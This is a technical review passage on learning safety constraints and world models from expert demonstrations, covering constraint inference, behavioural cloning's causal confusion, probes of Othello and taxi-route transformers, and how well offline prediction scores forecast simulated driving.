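1. A policy that enters the tube can't be sure of staying out of the failure set, so an expert who must avoid failure also avoids the tube. The failure set is part of the tube, so an expert who avoids the tube also avoids failure. The best policies are the same in both cases, and no amount of safe driving could show which set the expert had in mind.
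2. The learner's first, unconstrained policy includes enough randomness to visit every state. If the expert's policy is random enough to visit every state outside the tube, the ideal classifier gives each state the value ln(ρ_learner/ρ_expert), where ρ is how often each of them visits it. This is infinite exactly where the expert never goes, which is the tube.

When there are several tasks, the demonstrations together need to cover the safe states. Qadri and colleagues also tested the result with imperfect coverage, using a simulated car, a round obstacle and about 200 pairs of start and goal positions. An agile version of the car could change its speed and direction about twice as fast as a sluggish one. The constraint learned from each version resembled that version's tube, which the researchers had computed separately. The sluggish car's constraint was larger, and the agile car's tube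 was almost the same as the obstacle. The researchers think this is why people often have the impression that these methods recover the true failure set, since earlier studies mostly used agile systems.

This matters when a designer transfers the constraint to another machine. A car with brakes twice as good could stop from 10 metres per second in 5 metres, but the learned constraint still forbids it from being 6 metres from the tree at that speed, so the car will be safe but more cautious than it needs to be.

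A car with brakes half as good needs 20 metres to stop. At 15 metres from the tree, it violates no learned constraint but can no longer stop in time. A planner that has a model of this car's braking will predict that the car is heading for forbidden states and slow it down earlier, while a monitor that checks only the current state will react too late. Qadri and colleagues suggest that the planner may be overcautious if the demonstrator's car wasn't perfectly agile. That doesn't seem to follow from their definitions, because the worse car's tube contains the demonstrator's, so keeping the car out of its own tube also keeps it out of the demonstrator's.

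They suggest collecting demonstrations on several machines and forbidding only the states that all the learned constraints forbid, which should match the trees themselves more closely. Another option is to learn constraints on features that don't depend on the machine. CoCoRL's successful transfers are consistent with this, because its designers had supplied features such as an indicator for crashing.

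### Turning a learned constraint into a filter

If the machine stays the same, learning the tube is an advantage, because a safety filter needs to know when to intervene. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, use it to train a control barrier function, which gives each state x a number B(x) that is at least zero in the safe set. The filter takes a command from a controller that knows the goal and ignores safety, then changes it as little as possible so that

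dB/dt + α(B) ≥ 0.

The function α increases with B and is zero when B is zero, so B may fall quickly when the state is deep inside the safe set but can't fall any further at the edge.

Training B requires states labeled safe or unsafe. Yang and Sibai get these labels from a constraint inferred by the two-level method, with the safety-ignorant controller in place of the known reward. In four simulated tasks, they compared the resulting filters with ones trained on the true labels.

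| Task | Collisions, inferred labels | Successes, inferred labels | Collisions, true labels | Successes, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot passing an obstacle | 0% | 80.6% | 0% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| Car passing an obstacle | 1.8% | 97.6% | 0.3% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor avoiding the ground | 17.1% | 77.2% | 1.5% | 98.0% |

For the pendulum and car, inferring the constraint and being told it gave similar results. For the quadrotor, inferring it was much worse, though two earlier methods that learned from demonstrations crashed on at least 65% of runs. Part of the gap came from a time-saving approximation during training. Without that approximation, the quadrotor crashed on 9.3% of runs and succeeded on 87.6%.

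The experts were programs that already had a barrier function, so they had no odd habits. Even so, the point robot's learned constraint also forbade open space far from the obstacle, where the experts hadn't gone. Yang and Sibai point out that if an expert departs from the reference controller for reasons other than safety, the learner will treat the states the expert skipped as forbidden. For example, if an operator always swung wide of a window to avoid the glare, the learner would treat the floor beside the window as off limits.

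### Rewards the expert turned down

The two-level method needs unsafe trial runs, at least in simulation, and some methods that work from a fixed log need examples of rule-breaking. In *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) use a model to generate such examples. Their method, Counterfactual KKT, learns from the expert's runs how the machine responds to commands. It then slightly alters the commands in a short stretch of a recorded run and predicts what would have happened. If the altered version would have earned more reward, including an estimate of rewards still to come, the method treats it as forbidden.

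This is the shortcut argument, except that it assumes a perfect expert instead of using a probability. If the better alternative broke no constraint, the expert could have followed it, continued as well as possible afterwards and earned more in total, so the expert's run wouldn't have been optimal. If the run was optimal, the alternative must therefore break a constraint at some point. The proof assumes the true dynamics and exact values for later rewards, but the method uses learned approximations of both.

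The other part of the method uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard equations for an optimum under constraints. Roughly, if an expert stops short of a higher reward that the machine could have reached, the learner fits a constraint that would make stopping there optimal.

In four simulated mazes, the forbidden areas the method inferred overlapped the true ones by 71% on average, measured as the area in both divided by the area in either. ICSDICE, a competing method that also received runs that might break the rules, scored 43%. A planner using the inferred maps violated the constraints 4% to 9% of the time, compared with 14% to 21% with ICSDICE. Even with the true map, the planner violated them up to 6% of the time because it clipped corners.

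On five simulated robots, policies trained with the learned constraints had 35% to 97% fewer violations than policies trained with ICSDICE. For example, a four-legged robot with a barrier in its way averaged 15 violating steps out of 1,000 instead of 82. But an expert's log may contain little information about what happens after an action the expert never tried, and Zhang and colleagues list the model's quality away from the demonstrations as one of the method's limitations.

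### Staying close to familiar situations

Some recent methods rely on how familiar a state is instead of identifying a rule. In SafeQIL (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026), a classifier estimates how likely each state is to belong to the demonstrations. The learner receives the task's reward in familiar states and a penalty in unfamiliar ones. A cap based on the nearest demonstrated state also discourages the learner from overestimating the value of unfamiliar states. Unlike a clone, the learner can learn to return to familiar states after leaving them.

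People used a keyboard to record 40 demonstrations of each of four simulated tasks. The table shows average reward, then average safety cost, for the people, an unconstrained learner, SafeQIL, and VICRL, which infers an explicit constraint.

| Task | People | Unconstrained | SafeQIL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal past hazards | 11.4 / 0 | 27.5 / 49.2 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 |
| Circle within boundaries | 24.3 / 0 | 58.8 / 392.2 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 26.3 / 5.5 |
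| Drive to buttons | 14.1 / 0 | 19.5 / 299.3 | −3.8 / 70.1 | −14.1 / 34.7 |
| Push an object | 7.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 245.4 | −0.6 / 57.2 | −9.1 / 55.8 |

SafeQIL reduced the safety cost by 30% to 92% compared with the unconstrained learner. The people had no safety cost and got more reward than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks. On the circling task, VICRL was safer than SafeQIL and got almost the same reward. Each method had only three training runs, so some averages are very uncertain; SafeQIL's safety cost on the button task had a standard deviation of 73. SafeQIL also had to act in the simulator to learn, so these results don't show what a learner could achieve by watching alone.

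Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, apply a similar idea to robot arms that act on camera images. They call a region safe for a policy if the policy achieves its best success rate when the arm starts and stays there. To find this region, they generate views from positions near the demonstrated ones and check whether the goal is visible in each view and whether the view is familiar to the policy's own vision network. A recovery controller then steers the arm back whenever it is about to leave the region.

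In a simulated lifting task, this raised one policy's success rate from 92% to 100%, and from 50% to 79% with a similar-looking distractor object present. On a real arm without distractors, the same policy's success rate rose from 60% to 87%. These are big improvements in competence, but the arm could still carry an open jug of water over a laptop without leaving the region, as long as it could see its goal. The region's formal definition also implies that an arm that stays inside will eventually reach the goal, which is hard to accept literally given the failures with the distractor.

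### Rule, preference or habit

In the shortcut example, the evidence for a prohibition depended on the 90% figure, which came from an assumed goal. In the maximum-likelihood model, an operator who is free to use the lane does so 90% of the time if it is worth 2.2 units of reward more than the alternative. If the operator also dislikes the noise there enough to subtract 6.8 units, the rate falls to 1%. Ten trips without the lane would then be unsurprising, and a learner that doesn't know about the noise would infer a prohibition that doesn't exist. A blocked aisle could help distinguish the two explanations. If it made the lane worth 20 units more than any other route, an operator who merely disliked the lane would still use it.

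A mistaken assumption about the expert's skill has much the same effect. If a new employee takes a 60-second route because nobody has mentioned the 55-second one, Counterfactual KKT will mark the faster route as forbidden. Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest how much this could matter. A version of their method was given a single expert run and the information that the constraint was a limit on position. It estimated the limit at −2.98 for one robot, close to the true value of −3. It estimated −2.05 for another robot with the same true limit, whose demonstrations fitted the equations for an optimum less well.

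CoCoRL's safety guarantee requires every demonstration to be safe, though it doesn't require a known reward or a skilled expert. Real drivers speed, and if one averages ten minutes of speeding per trip, the safe set expands to include that much speeding. A single lapse has a more drastic effect in the maximum-likelihood model, where one trip through the pedestrian lane gives the prohibition a probability of zero.

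Habits are the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Suppose a learner starts with a 1% probability that the lane is forbidden, a 1% probability that the operator avoids it out of habit, and a 98% probability that neither is true. After ten trips on which the operator passes up the tempting lane, the first two probabilities are about 50% each. A longer log of the same trips won't separate them, because the operator would avoid the lane in either case.

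Logs from several operators would help more than a longer log from one. If one operator in five has such a habit, the probability that six independent operators all have it is 0.2⁶, or 0.000064. But if the same supervisor trained all six, they may all have learned it from that supervisor. If the learner can send queries, asking the operator would be even quicker.

Without that option, a designer might prefer to keep the doubtful rule, since obeying a habit usually just takes extra time, while breaking a real rule could kill a pedestrian. But keeping the rule is sometimes more dangerous. A car that has learned never to drive on the hard shoulder, because no careful driver in its log needed to, won't use it to avoid a crash.

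## Experiments on what action predictors know about the world

A log of an operator's trips may fit several explanations, but a network trained on it makes specific predictions, and researchers can study how. They can inspect the network's activations, change the situation it faces, or let it act. The first well-known studies of this kind used a board game and a street map.

### Othello boards inside a network

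In Othello, each move flips some of the opponent's discs, so the legal moves depend on everything that has happened so far. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next move in millions of games. The game transcripts listed only moves, such as "E6", with no boards or rules. At its best, the network made legal moves 99.99% of the time, according to *Representation in large language models* (2025). A version trained without a quarter of the game tree still made legal moves 99.98% of the time in ordinary games, so stored positions can't explain the result.

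To test whether the network represents the board, Li and colleagues trained probes, which are small separate models, to identify the contents of each square from the network's activations. The probes succeeded, but they were nonlinear, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that such a probe might compute the board itself instead of finding it in the activations. Two further results largely answer this concern. When Li and colleagues edited the activations to change the board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. Nanda and colleagues (2023) then found that a linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, was enough if it classified discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that the linear probe is more than 99% accurate from the end of the fourth layer onwards.

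Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that they had learned very similar features of the board.

Othello is a favourable case, though. The list of moves determines the board, whereas a warehouse log may leave out the radio call that made the operator stop. The legality test is also easy to pass, because any legal move gets full credit, however bad it is.

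### Taxi routes through Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that checking whether moves are legal can be a weak test. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, where play continues until the grid is full, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a valid move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

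Two street corners might both allow a turn north or east and differ only three turns later, so a test of the next turn alone would miss the difference. They therefore tested longer sequences. If two routes lead to the same intersection, a predictor with a correct map should accept the same continuations after both. If the routes lead to different intersections, it should accept some continuations after only one of them.

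The researchers applied these tests to transformers trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan, on a map of 4,580 intersections connected by 9,846 streets. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. Some models learned from shortest paths, some from shortest paths on a map with altered distances, and some from random walks. Nearly all the turns the models predicted were valid, and the models usually found the shortest route.

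The models did badly on the longer tests. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by a model's taxi routes, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. The model's navigation also failed when it was forced to take detours. They found similar incoherence in models trained on Othello and logic puzzles.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) re-examined the model trained on random walks by studying its activations. For 99.6% of the intersections, they could identify the intersection from the activations with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the model had also learned the streets, they inserted its internal signal for one intersection, supplied a move, and recorded which intersection's signal grew most. The correct next intersection's signal grew most for 76.6% of the streets they tested, and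 was among the top five for 93.3%.

A separate signal represented the direction of the destination. Removing this signal left the taxi's moves legal but made the taxi much worse at reaching distant places. The model therefore had a good map and tracked both its position and the direction of its destination.

Beckmann and colleagues trace the failures to how the model represents position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activation, and when the signal for the true intersection is weak, the signal for another can override it. The taxi then makes a move that would be legal somewhere else. In one group of these failures, removing the interference reduced the probability of an illegal move by 80%.

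The signal was weakest when the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. Such situations made up 0.1% of those in training but 5.4% of those in the test that Vafa and colleagues used to draw the map. Detours also pushed the taxi into these situations. In Beckmann and colleagues' version of the detour test, a program often forced the taxi to take the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability, and the model made an illegal move on 25.6% of rides.

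The two papers disagree more about what the failures mean than about whether they happened. An incoherent set of routes doesn't prove that the model's internal map is incoherent. But the failures still matter in practice, because a designer should expect distribution shift once the model starts acting in the expert's place.

The favourable result about the map also comes from a model trained on random walks. A random walk takes a taxi down streets that a driver in a hurry would never use, so the data show where those streets lead. An expert's journeys have less of this variety.

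### Brake lights and held keys

Extra information can make a clone worse. In an example from de Haan and colleagues (2019), a learner sees a brake light that comes on when the driver brakes. Because braking usually lasts for a while, the light is an excellent predictor of whether the driver will brake next, but it is useless for deciding when to start braking.

Suppose a log of an expert's driving has 1,000 video frames at 20 frames per second, with five stops of 40 frames each. A learner that brakes whenever the brake light was on in the previous frame misses the first frame of each stop and brakes for one frame too long at the end. It makes ten errors, so it is right 99% of the time. Once the learner is driving, the light shows its own braking, so if the light is off at the start, the learner will never brake.

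A learner that samples from accurate probabilities based on the light does a little better. The driver starts braking in five of about 800 frames with the light off, so the learner will start braking about once every eight seconds, whether or not there is an obstacle. This is a form of causal confusion, in which a policy relies on a feature that accompanies the right action without being a reason for it. The compass in the ant maze was another example, but it caused trouble only when the wind changed. Here, handing control to the learner is enough to cause trouble, because the cue came from the driver's actions.

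The same thing happens in video games, where players hold keys down for many frames. In *Pixels to Play*, Yue, Green and colleagues (2025) trained a clone on recordings of people playing 3D games. It scored well on recorded play but played badly until the researchers hid its past actions. Hiding them also kept the clone from learning one pattern in how people play the racing game *Need for Speed*. Players can put the car into gear at any time during the countdown, and those who haven't done so yet become more likely to as the countdown goes on.

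### More hours of play and larger models

The same group later put the past actions back and reported that scale reduced the problem. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) collected more than 8,300 hours of human play (over 650 million image-action pairs). They used about 7,000 hours for the scaling experiments, training networks with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.2 billion parameters on 6% to 100% of this data.

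They began with a toy version of the braking problem. The learner saw whether there was an obstacle, whether the brake light was on, and three random numbers. The researchers measured

c = ln p(brake | obstacle, light off) − ln p(brake | no obstacle, light on).

A learner that assigns braking probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to these two situations scores 2.2. A learner that mostly copies the light assigns probabilities of 0.01 and 0.98 and scores −4.6. Deeper networks reached high scores faster. A network with no nonlinear layers made no progress, although a simple linear rule would have solved the problem.

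The toy data include frames that separate the obstacle from the light. Each time an obstacle appears, there is one frame with the obstacle and no light, and each time it goes away, there is one with the light and no obstacle. These frames are rare, but a larger dataset has more of them, and a better network can make more use of them. More data or a better network can't help in this way with the goods lifts, because the operator never pressed the red button.

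Real games don't come with a list of true causes, so Yue and colleagues measured only how much the model used the images. They replaced some frames with frames from another scene in the same game, kept the record of past actions the same, and calculated how much the model's predictions changed. A large change means the model wasn't just repeating its last key press. This score generally rose with model size and the amount of data, except when there were only about 30 million frames.

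But the score can't show what the model uses in the images. A clone that relied on a brake light on the dashboard would also respond strongly to swapped frames, because the swap would change the light as well as the road. The score also kept rising after models had begun to overfit, and the researchers note that reliance on images and good generalization don't always go together.

The difference barely shows up in ordinary test loss, which the researchers measured as perplexity (the exponential of the average log loss) for keyboard actions. On the curve they fitted for the largest model, increasing the data from 30 million to 500 million frames lowers the loss from about 1.146 to 1.129. With unlimited data, the curve would approach 1.111.

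The evidence from actual play is encouraging but limited. In a simple shooting game, the largest model landed 37 more hits than it took, and the smallest landed 24 more. In a hovercraft race, the 300-million-parameter model was as fast as the largest, and the 600-million-parameter model was the slowest. These results are averages of three runs. In commercial games, the judges preferred the largest model's play. They didn't know which model they were watching, but they were the researchers themselves and saw only the best of three attempts. The training data also included some corrections by people who took over when an earlier model got stuck, which gave the learner a little of the help that DAgger provides.

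In one test in the shooter *Quake*, the player has to press three red buttons on the walls of a maze to open a door. Without instructions, the model consistently failed to press all three. Yue and colleagues explain that skipping a button changes the player's behaviour only slightly, so imitation puts little emphasis on pressing every one. The model succeeded much more often when told to "press the red button." It could evidently press the buttons, but predicting players' actions hadn't taught it to do so reliably when it needed to open the door.

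### Learning to experiment by watching

A passive learner can still learn how to find out what it doesn't know. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) simulated a system of five variables, A to E, some of which influenced others. The connections changed in every episode. An expert program first set each variable in turn and observed the effects on the rest. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best intervention. The learner was trained to imitate this expert's actions.

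In the training data, D never influenced E, even indirectly, but in the test, D was either the strongest influence on E or lay on the path from the strongest influence to E. The clone carried out the experiments, found the connection, and used it to earn close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the optimal ones more closely than they matched those of any of four simpler rules, such as repeating whichever intervention had produced the highest value so far.

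In a second version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered in each episode. The clone learned to test only those five, even in combinations that had not appeared in training. Further experiments used images, verbal explanations, and the language model Chinchilla, which could apply such strategies after a few worked examples with explanations.

This result is consistent with the argument about the two lifts. The clone had no information about D's effect on E until it changed D, and the researchers confirmed that watching alone at test time wasn't enough. It had learned a procedure from the log. If an operator tried every button on arriving at each new building, a clone could learn to do the same and would soon find out what red does. It wouldn't learn that habit from the log of an operator who always pressed green.

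These experiments also carried no risk, because setting a variable in the simulator couldn't break anything or stop the expert from running the next test. In a warehouse, the learner would need to copy an expert who experiments safely, and the study didn't include dangerous variables to test whether a clone would learn that caution.

### Predicting the next situation as well as the action

Other methods add a prediction of the world to the prediction of the action. A predictive inverse dynamics model has two parts. A state predictor estimates where the expert will be a moment later, and an inverse dynamics model chooses an action to get there. Schäfer, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *When does predictive inverse dynamics outperform behavior cloning?*, write the combination as

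π(a | s) = ∫ p(s′ | s) π(a | s, s′) ds′,

where s′ is the future situation.

The advantage is clearest where the expert might do either of two things. Suppose an operator at the end of an aisle steers left (−1) half the time and right (+1) the other half. A clone that must give a single number and minimizes squared error will predict 0, which steers straight into the shelves and has an expected squared error of 1. If the learner knows that the forklift will be on the left a moment later, it can predict −1 with no error. Schäfer and colleagues prove that, with perfect knowledge of the future situation, the expected error falls by

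Δ = E[Var(E[a | s, s′] | s)].

This is the variance in the expert's average action that the future situation explains, which is 1 in the example. In practice the learner has only a prediction of that situation, and errors in the prediction reduce the gain. The proof applies to learners that predict a single value. A clone that gives separate probabilities to left and right doesn't have to average them, but the researchers expect similar benefits for such learners.

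Microsoft's blog post about this work, *Rethinking imitation learning with Predictive Inverse Dynamics Models*, says that the method can match behavioural cloning with "as few as one-fifth the demonstrations". This is true in the best case. The table shows the number of demonstrations cloning needed, as a multiple of the number the method needed, to reach a given share of the best achievable performance in four simple navigation tasks.

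| Task | 80% of best | 90% of best | 95% of best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four room | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Zigzag | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.33 |
| Maze | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Multiroom | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 |

The factor of five comes only from the maze, and the average is a little over three. On a single route of about 36 seconds in a modern 3D video game, the method succeeded 87% of the time with 15 demonstrations, 40% fewer than the 25 that cloning needed to reach 81%.

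These savings don't require a world model in the sense used here. The state predictor receives no action as input, so it predicts where the expert tends to go, not what would happen after a different action. In the 3D game, it just picked one recorded demonstration and looked up what came next.

The inverse model learns something about how actions change the world, and it may be easier to learn than the expert's policy. *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (2026) argues that this is because the mapping from a change to the action that caused it is often simpler and less random than the expert's choices. But the model learns only about the changes that appear in the data.

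### An audit of world-prediction training

Some developers now train language-model agents to predict what they will observe after each action, hoping that this will help the agents act better. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, tested whether the correctness of those predictions explains the improvement. They rewarded one version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model, for predictions that resembled the true next observation. They rewarded a second version for predictions that resembled an observation from elsewhere in the data, and decided each of a third version's rewards by coin toss.

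The table gives results in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. In some runs the agent received a list of permitted actions, and in others it had to write its own.

| Training | Correct predictions | List: solved in one attempt | List: solved within 64 | No list: solved in one attempt | No list: solved within 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
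| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% | 9.0% | 52.9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% | 14.5% | 70.8% |
| Random rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% | 14.3% | 74.1% |

Training on mismatched observations made the model much better at the tasks, even though it became much worse at predicting the world. Training on true observations gave a small advantage in single attempts with a list, but a disadvantage without one. In a second set of tasks, ScienceWorld, true observations raised prediction accuracy from 37% to 72%, but success in one attempt rose only from 0.7% to 1.7%.

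Che and colleagues found that all the trained agents compared more possible actions and spent less time repeating cycles of actions than the untrained agent. With a list, the untrained agent spent 25% of its steps repeating a cycle, compared with 2% to 3% for the three versions in the table. One agent trained on mismatched observations was holding an apple and wrongly concluded that a microwave wouldn't heat it. The agent considered the stove, then tried the microwave anyway and completed the task. Being willing to try things helps in a text game, but it doesn't adequately replace knowing the consequences when a mistake can hurt someone.

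In its two main environments, the audit tests one fairly small model, and another language model judged whether that model's predictions were right. The audit also doesn't test agents that use their predictions to plan, like the planners in Nam and colleagues' benchmark. But it shows that without a control group, better performance after training on world prediction isn't evidence of a better world model.

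The same caution applies to agents trained on recorded play. *Game2Player* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model on 307 hours of play by other AI systems and tested it on 50 games it had never seen. Its average progress rose from 14.3% to 31.2%. The improvement could come from knowledge of how game worlds tend to respond or from better habits of play, such as not repeating an action that has no effect. The training deliberately gave such repetitions less weight.

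### Writing down the rules of a game

Another approach is to ask a model to state the rules explicitly. In *From Gameplay Traces to Game Mechanics*, Jiwatode, Dockhorn and Rosenhahn (2026) gave language models recordings of simple arcade games and asked them to reconstruct each game in a language designed for describing games. A rule in this language might specify that a character who walks into a wall steps back. The researchers chose nine varied games from a pool of 80 and made ten recordings of each, none longer than ten frames.

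The model wrote the rules using two methods. In one, it wrote them directly. In the other, it first drew up a causal model of the game, listing its parts and how they affected one another, and then translated this into rules. Other language models were given the true rules but not told which method had produced each answer, and they chose the causal version in up to 81% of comparisons. The causal method also produced fewer rules that contradicted one another.

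Such a preference is relative, so the better of two reconstructions could still be badly wrong. The other two measures compared the texts of the rules or their descriptions, and none of the three involved running the reconstructed game to check whether it behaved like the original. For example, a version in which walking into a wall kills the character might read much like the original but play very differently.

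Some of the knowledge may have come from outside the recordings. Depending on the condition, the model's input ranged from bare grids of symbols to a description of the game or most of its code. In a separate task, models had to identify games from recordings with the help of written descriptions. Qwen3-8B was correct about 80% of the time with expert descriptions, but only about 45% when it wrote its own from the games' names. The models evidently hadn't learned the games well beforehand and relied heavily on information from people.

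One practical advantage of explicit rules over a network's activations is that an engineer can read them. If no recording shows a character touching the water, the engineer can see that the rule about water is a guess and test it before relying on it.

### Which tests detect a usable world model

The lift operator's log can be used to compare these tests. Suppose a clone has learned which floor it is on, always predicts green, and also predicts the next floor. It has no information about the red button.

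| Test | Would this clone pass? | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Are its predicted actions valid? | Yes | It knows some actions that work |
| Can a probe identify the floor? | Yes | Its activations contain the floor, or clues to it |
| Does editing the floor change its prediction of the next floor? | Yes | It uses the floor to make predictions |
| Does it use its camera more than its past actions? | Yes | It responds to something in the image |
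| Does it predict the result of pressing red? | Not in both warehouses | It knows the effect of an action the operator didn't take |

A network can pass the first four tests without the knowledge that distinguishes the two warehouses. Probe results are the easiest to over-interpret, because a probe may pick up any feature that correlates with the floor, such as wall colour. Editing gives stronger evidence, since it shows that the network uses what the researchers found, but a network can use the current floor correctly without knowing what every button does.

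Only the last test compares a prediction about an untried action with what really happens. Beckmann and colleagues came close when they supplied an intersection and a move and looked for the next intersection, but their random walks had probably covered most of those streets. Nam and colleagues' new tasks and the either-or questions for general agents also test knowledge of consequences, if the tasks can't be solved by repeating the expert's habits. Lampinen and colleagues' test instead detects the ability to build the missing part of a world model by acting.

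To be usable, a model must also keep working after the learner takes over from the expert. The taxi model could represent streets correctly and still lose track of its location on a long detour, so a designer would need to test what it has learned about the consequences of actions in the situations the learner creates. To check the model's answers, someone must also find out what the red button does by pressing it, either in the lift or in a simulator known to be accurate.

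## Experiments on whether prediction scores forecast performance

A driving simulator lets researchers score the same model twice, first on predicting the driver's actions in a recorded log (open-loop) and then on driving the car itself (closed-loop). If the models that predict best also drive best, a designer could use the log alone to decide when to let a model drive.

### Forty-five simulated drivers

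In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) compared prediction scores with driving performance for 45 neural networks in CARLA, a simulator of urban traffic. The expert was a program with access to the exact map and the position of every car and pedestrian. The networks learned to predict its steering angle from a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command, such as an instruction to turn left. They differed in depth, training method and amount of training data, which ranged from 12 minutes to 80 hours of driving. The expert program still controlled the throttle and brake during the test, so the networks only steered.

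The researchers saved each network at several points during training and had it attempt 25 journeys in a town and weather it had never seen. They set aside the half with the worst prediction scores, then compared the remaining networks' squared steering error with their success rate. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.39, so prediction error accounted for about 15% of the variation in success. Leaving out the worst models tends to weaken a correlation, because they are the easiest to identify. The comparison is still relevant to a designer considering handover, who is also choosing among the better models.

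Changing the test data raised the correlation to 0.54 when the log included driving with random noise added to the steering, and to 0.77 when the researchers scored the networks on images from three cameras, two of which faced 30 degrees to the left and right. The side cameras show roughly the view from a car that has turned off course, so their images test whether a network can recover. Pomerleau had used shifted views like these to train his van.

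Other error measures also improved the correlation with success, even with the forward camera alone. Absolute error reached 0.61. A measure that checked only whether the network chose left, right or straight ahead reached 0.65, and one that counted errors above a set fraction of the expert's steering angle reached 0.64. Weighting errors by the car's speed didn't improve the correlation further, although a mistake at high speed does more damage.

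Codevilla and colleagues also used the scores as a designer would, to pick the best driver from a small group. Choosing the driver with the lowest squared error picked the best one in 6 of 12 groups, and using the measure based on a fraction of the steering angle did so in 10.

Two of the networks had similar prediction errors, but one completed most of its journeys and the other crashed on every one, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. The main visible difference between them on the log was one large, brief error in a turn. An average can hide this kind of weakness. On recordings of real driving, three existing networks had accuracies of 78.0% to 83.3% overall but only 32.4% to 50.7% in turns. None of these three networks was used to drive, so the recordings can't show which would have been safest.

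### How a good average can hide a crash

Suppose a forklift's log has 10,000 steps, ten per second. The operator brakes on 1% of them, in ten stops of ten steps each. Four learners predict whether the operator will brake.

| Learner | Accuracy | Braking steps predicted | After handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never brakes | 99.0% | 0% | Drives through all ten stops |
| Brakes at every stop, and on 2% of other steps | 98.0% | 100% | Jerky, but stops every time |
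| Starts braking one step late | 99.9% | 90% | Stops slightly late |
| Misses one whole stop | 99.9% | 90% | Hits whatever was there |

Accuracy ranks the learner that never brakes above the one that always stops in time. Scoring the braking steps separately fixes this, but it gives the last two learners the same score because both miss ten steps. One starts braking a tenth of a second late at every stop, which adds 20 centimetres each time at two metres per second. The other misses a whole stop, which could kill someone. Counting stops separates them, since the first learner makes all ten and the second makes nine.

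The designer also has to decide how bad each kind of error is, because the log doesn't contain that information. If a missed stop is as bad as 1,000 needless touches of the brake, the learner that never brakes has a total penalty of 10,000 and the jerky one has a total penalty of 198.

Scoring on the log also overstates how well the learner that never brakes would perform, because the operator's braking slows the forklift after each step where the learner fails to predict braking. After handover, the forklift would still be at full speed.

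Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, explain the discrepancy similarly. Recorded driving is almost entirely uneventful, small errors can build up once the model is driving, and distance from the expert's path is a crude measure of safety. In their example, a car could merge into the lane on its left or its right, and the two manoeuvres can have the same distance error even if one lane is empty and the other has a car in it.

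Scoring plans by their distance from the expert's path can even rank a crash above a safe plan. If a driver passes two metres to the left of a pallet, a plan to pass two metres to the right is four metres from the driver's path, while a plan to drive into the pallet is only two metres from it.

### Giving more weight to uncertain moments

Aich and colleagues repeated the comparison under harder conditions. They tested 82 versions of a driving model on 36 CARLA routes that averaged 1.5 kilometres, with the models controlling speed as well as steering. Their main closed-loop measure was the driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and traffic offences.

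The measures that had done best in the 2018 study did much worse here. The measure based on steering left, right or straight correlated with the driving score at 0.22, and the one based on a fraction of the steering angle at 0.56. The best of the earlier measures reached 0.61.

The researchers suspected that models fail mainly at moments when they are unsure, so they gave errors at those moments more weight. To measure uncertainty, they ran each model several times on the same input while randomly switching off parts of the network, a technique called dropout. If the predictions varied widely, the model was unsure. For a given error measure, the weighted score is the average over the log of

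uᵞ × error,

where u is the variance of the predictions and γ controls how much that variance counts. The final metric is a weighted sum of such averages.

For example, 99 of 100 frames might show a straight aisle and one a crossing. Model A has an error of 0.02 in the aisle and 0.50 at the crossing, which averages 0.025. Model B has errors of 0.03 and 0.05, which average 0.030, so A scores better. If the crossing counts 50 times as much because both models' predictions are uncertain there, A's score becomes 0.270 and B's becomes 0.055.

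The new metric had a correlation of 0.69 with the driving score, which rose to 0.80 when the researchers measured uncertainty by the disagreement among several networks instead of by dropout. These gains are useful, but a correlation of 0.80 leaves about a third of the variation in driving unexplained. The paper also describes the weights in the sum as optimized and doesn't mention a separate set of models for tuning them, so part of the gain may come from fitting these 82 models. The researchers deliberately impaired some of the models with dropout while they drove. This gave a wide range of driving quality, which probably makes a high correlation easier to get than it would be among models that are all good.

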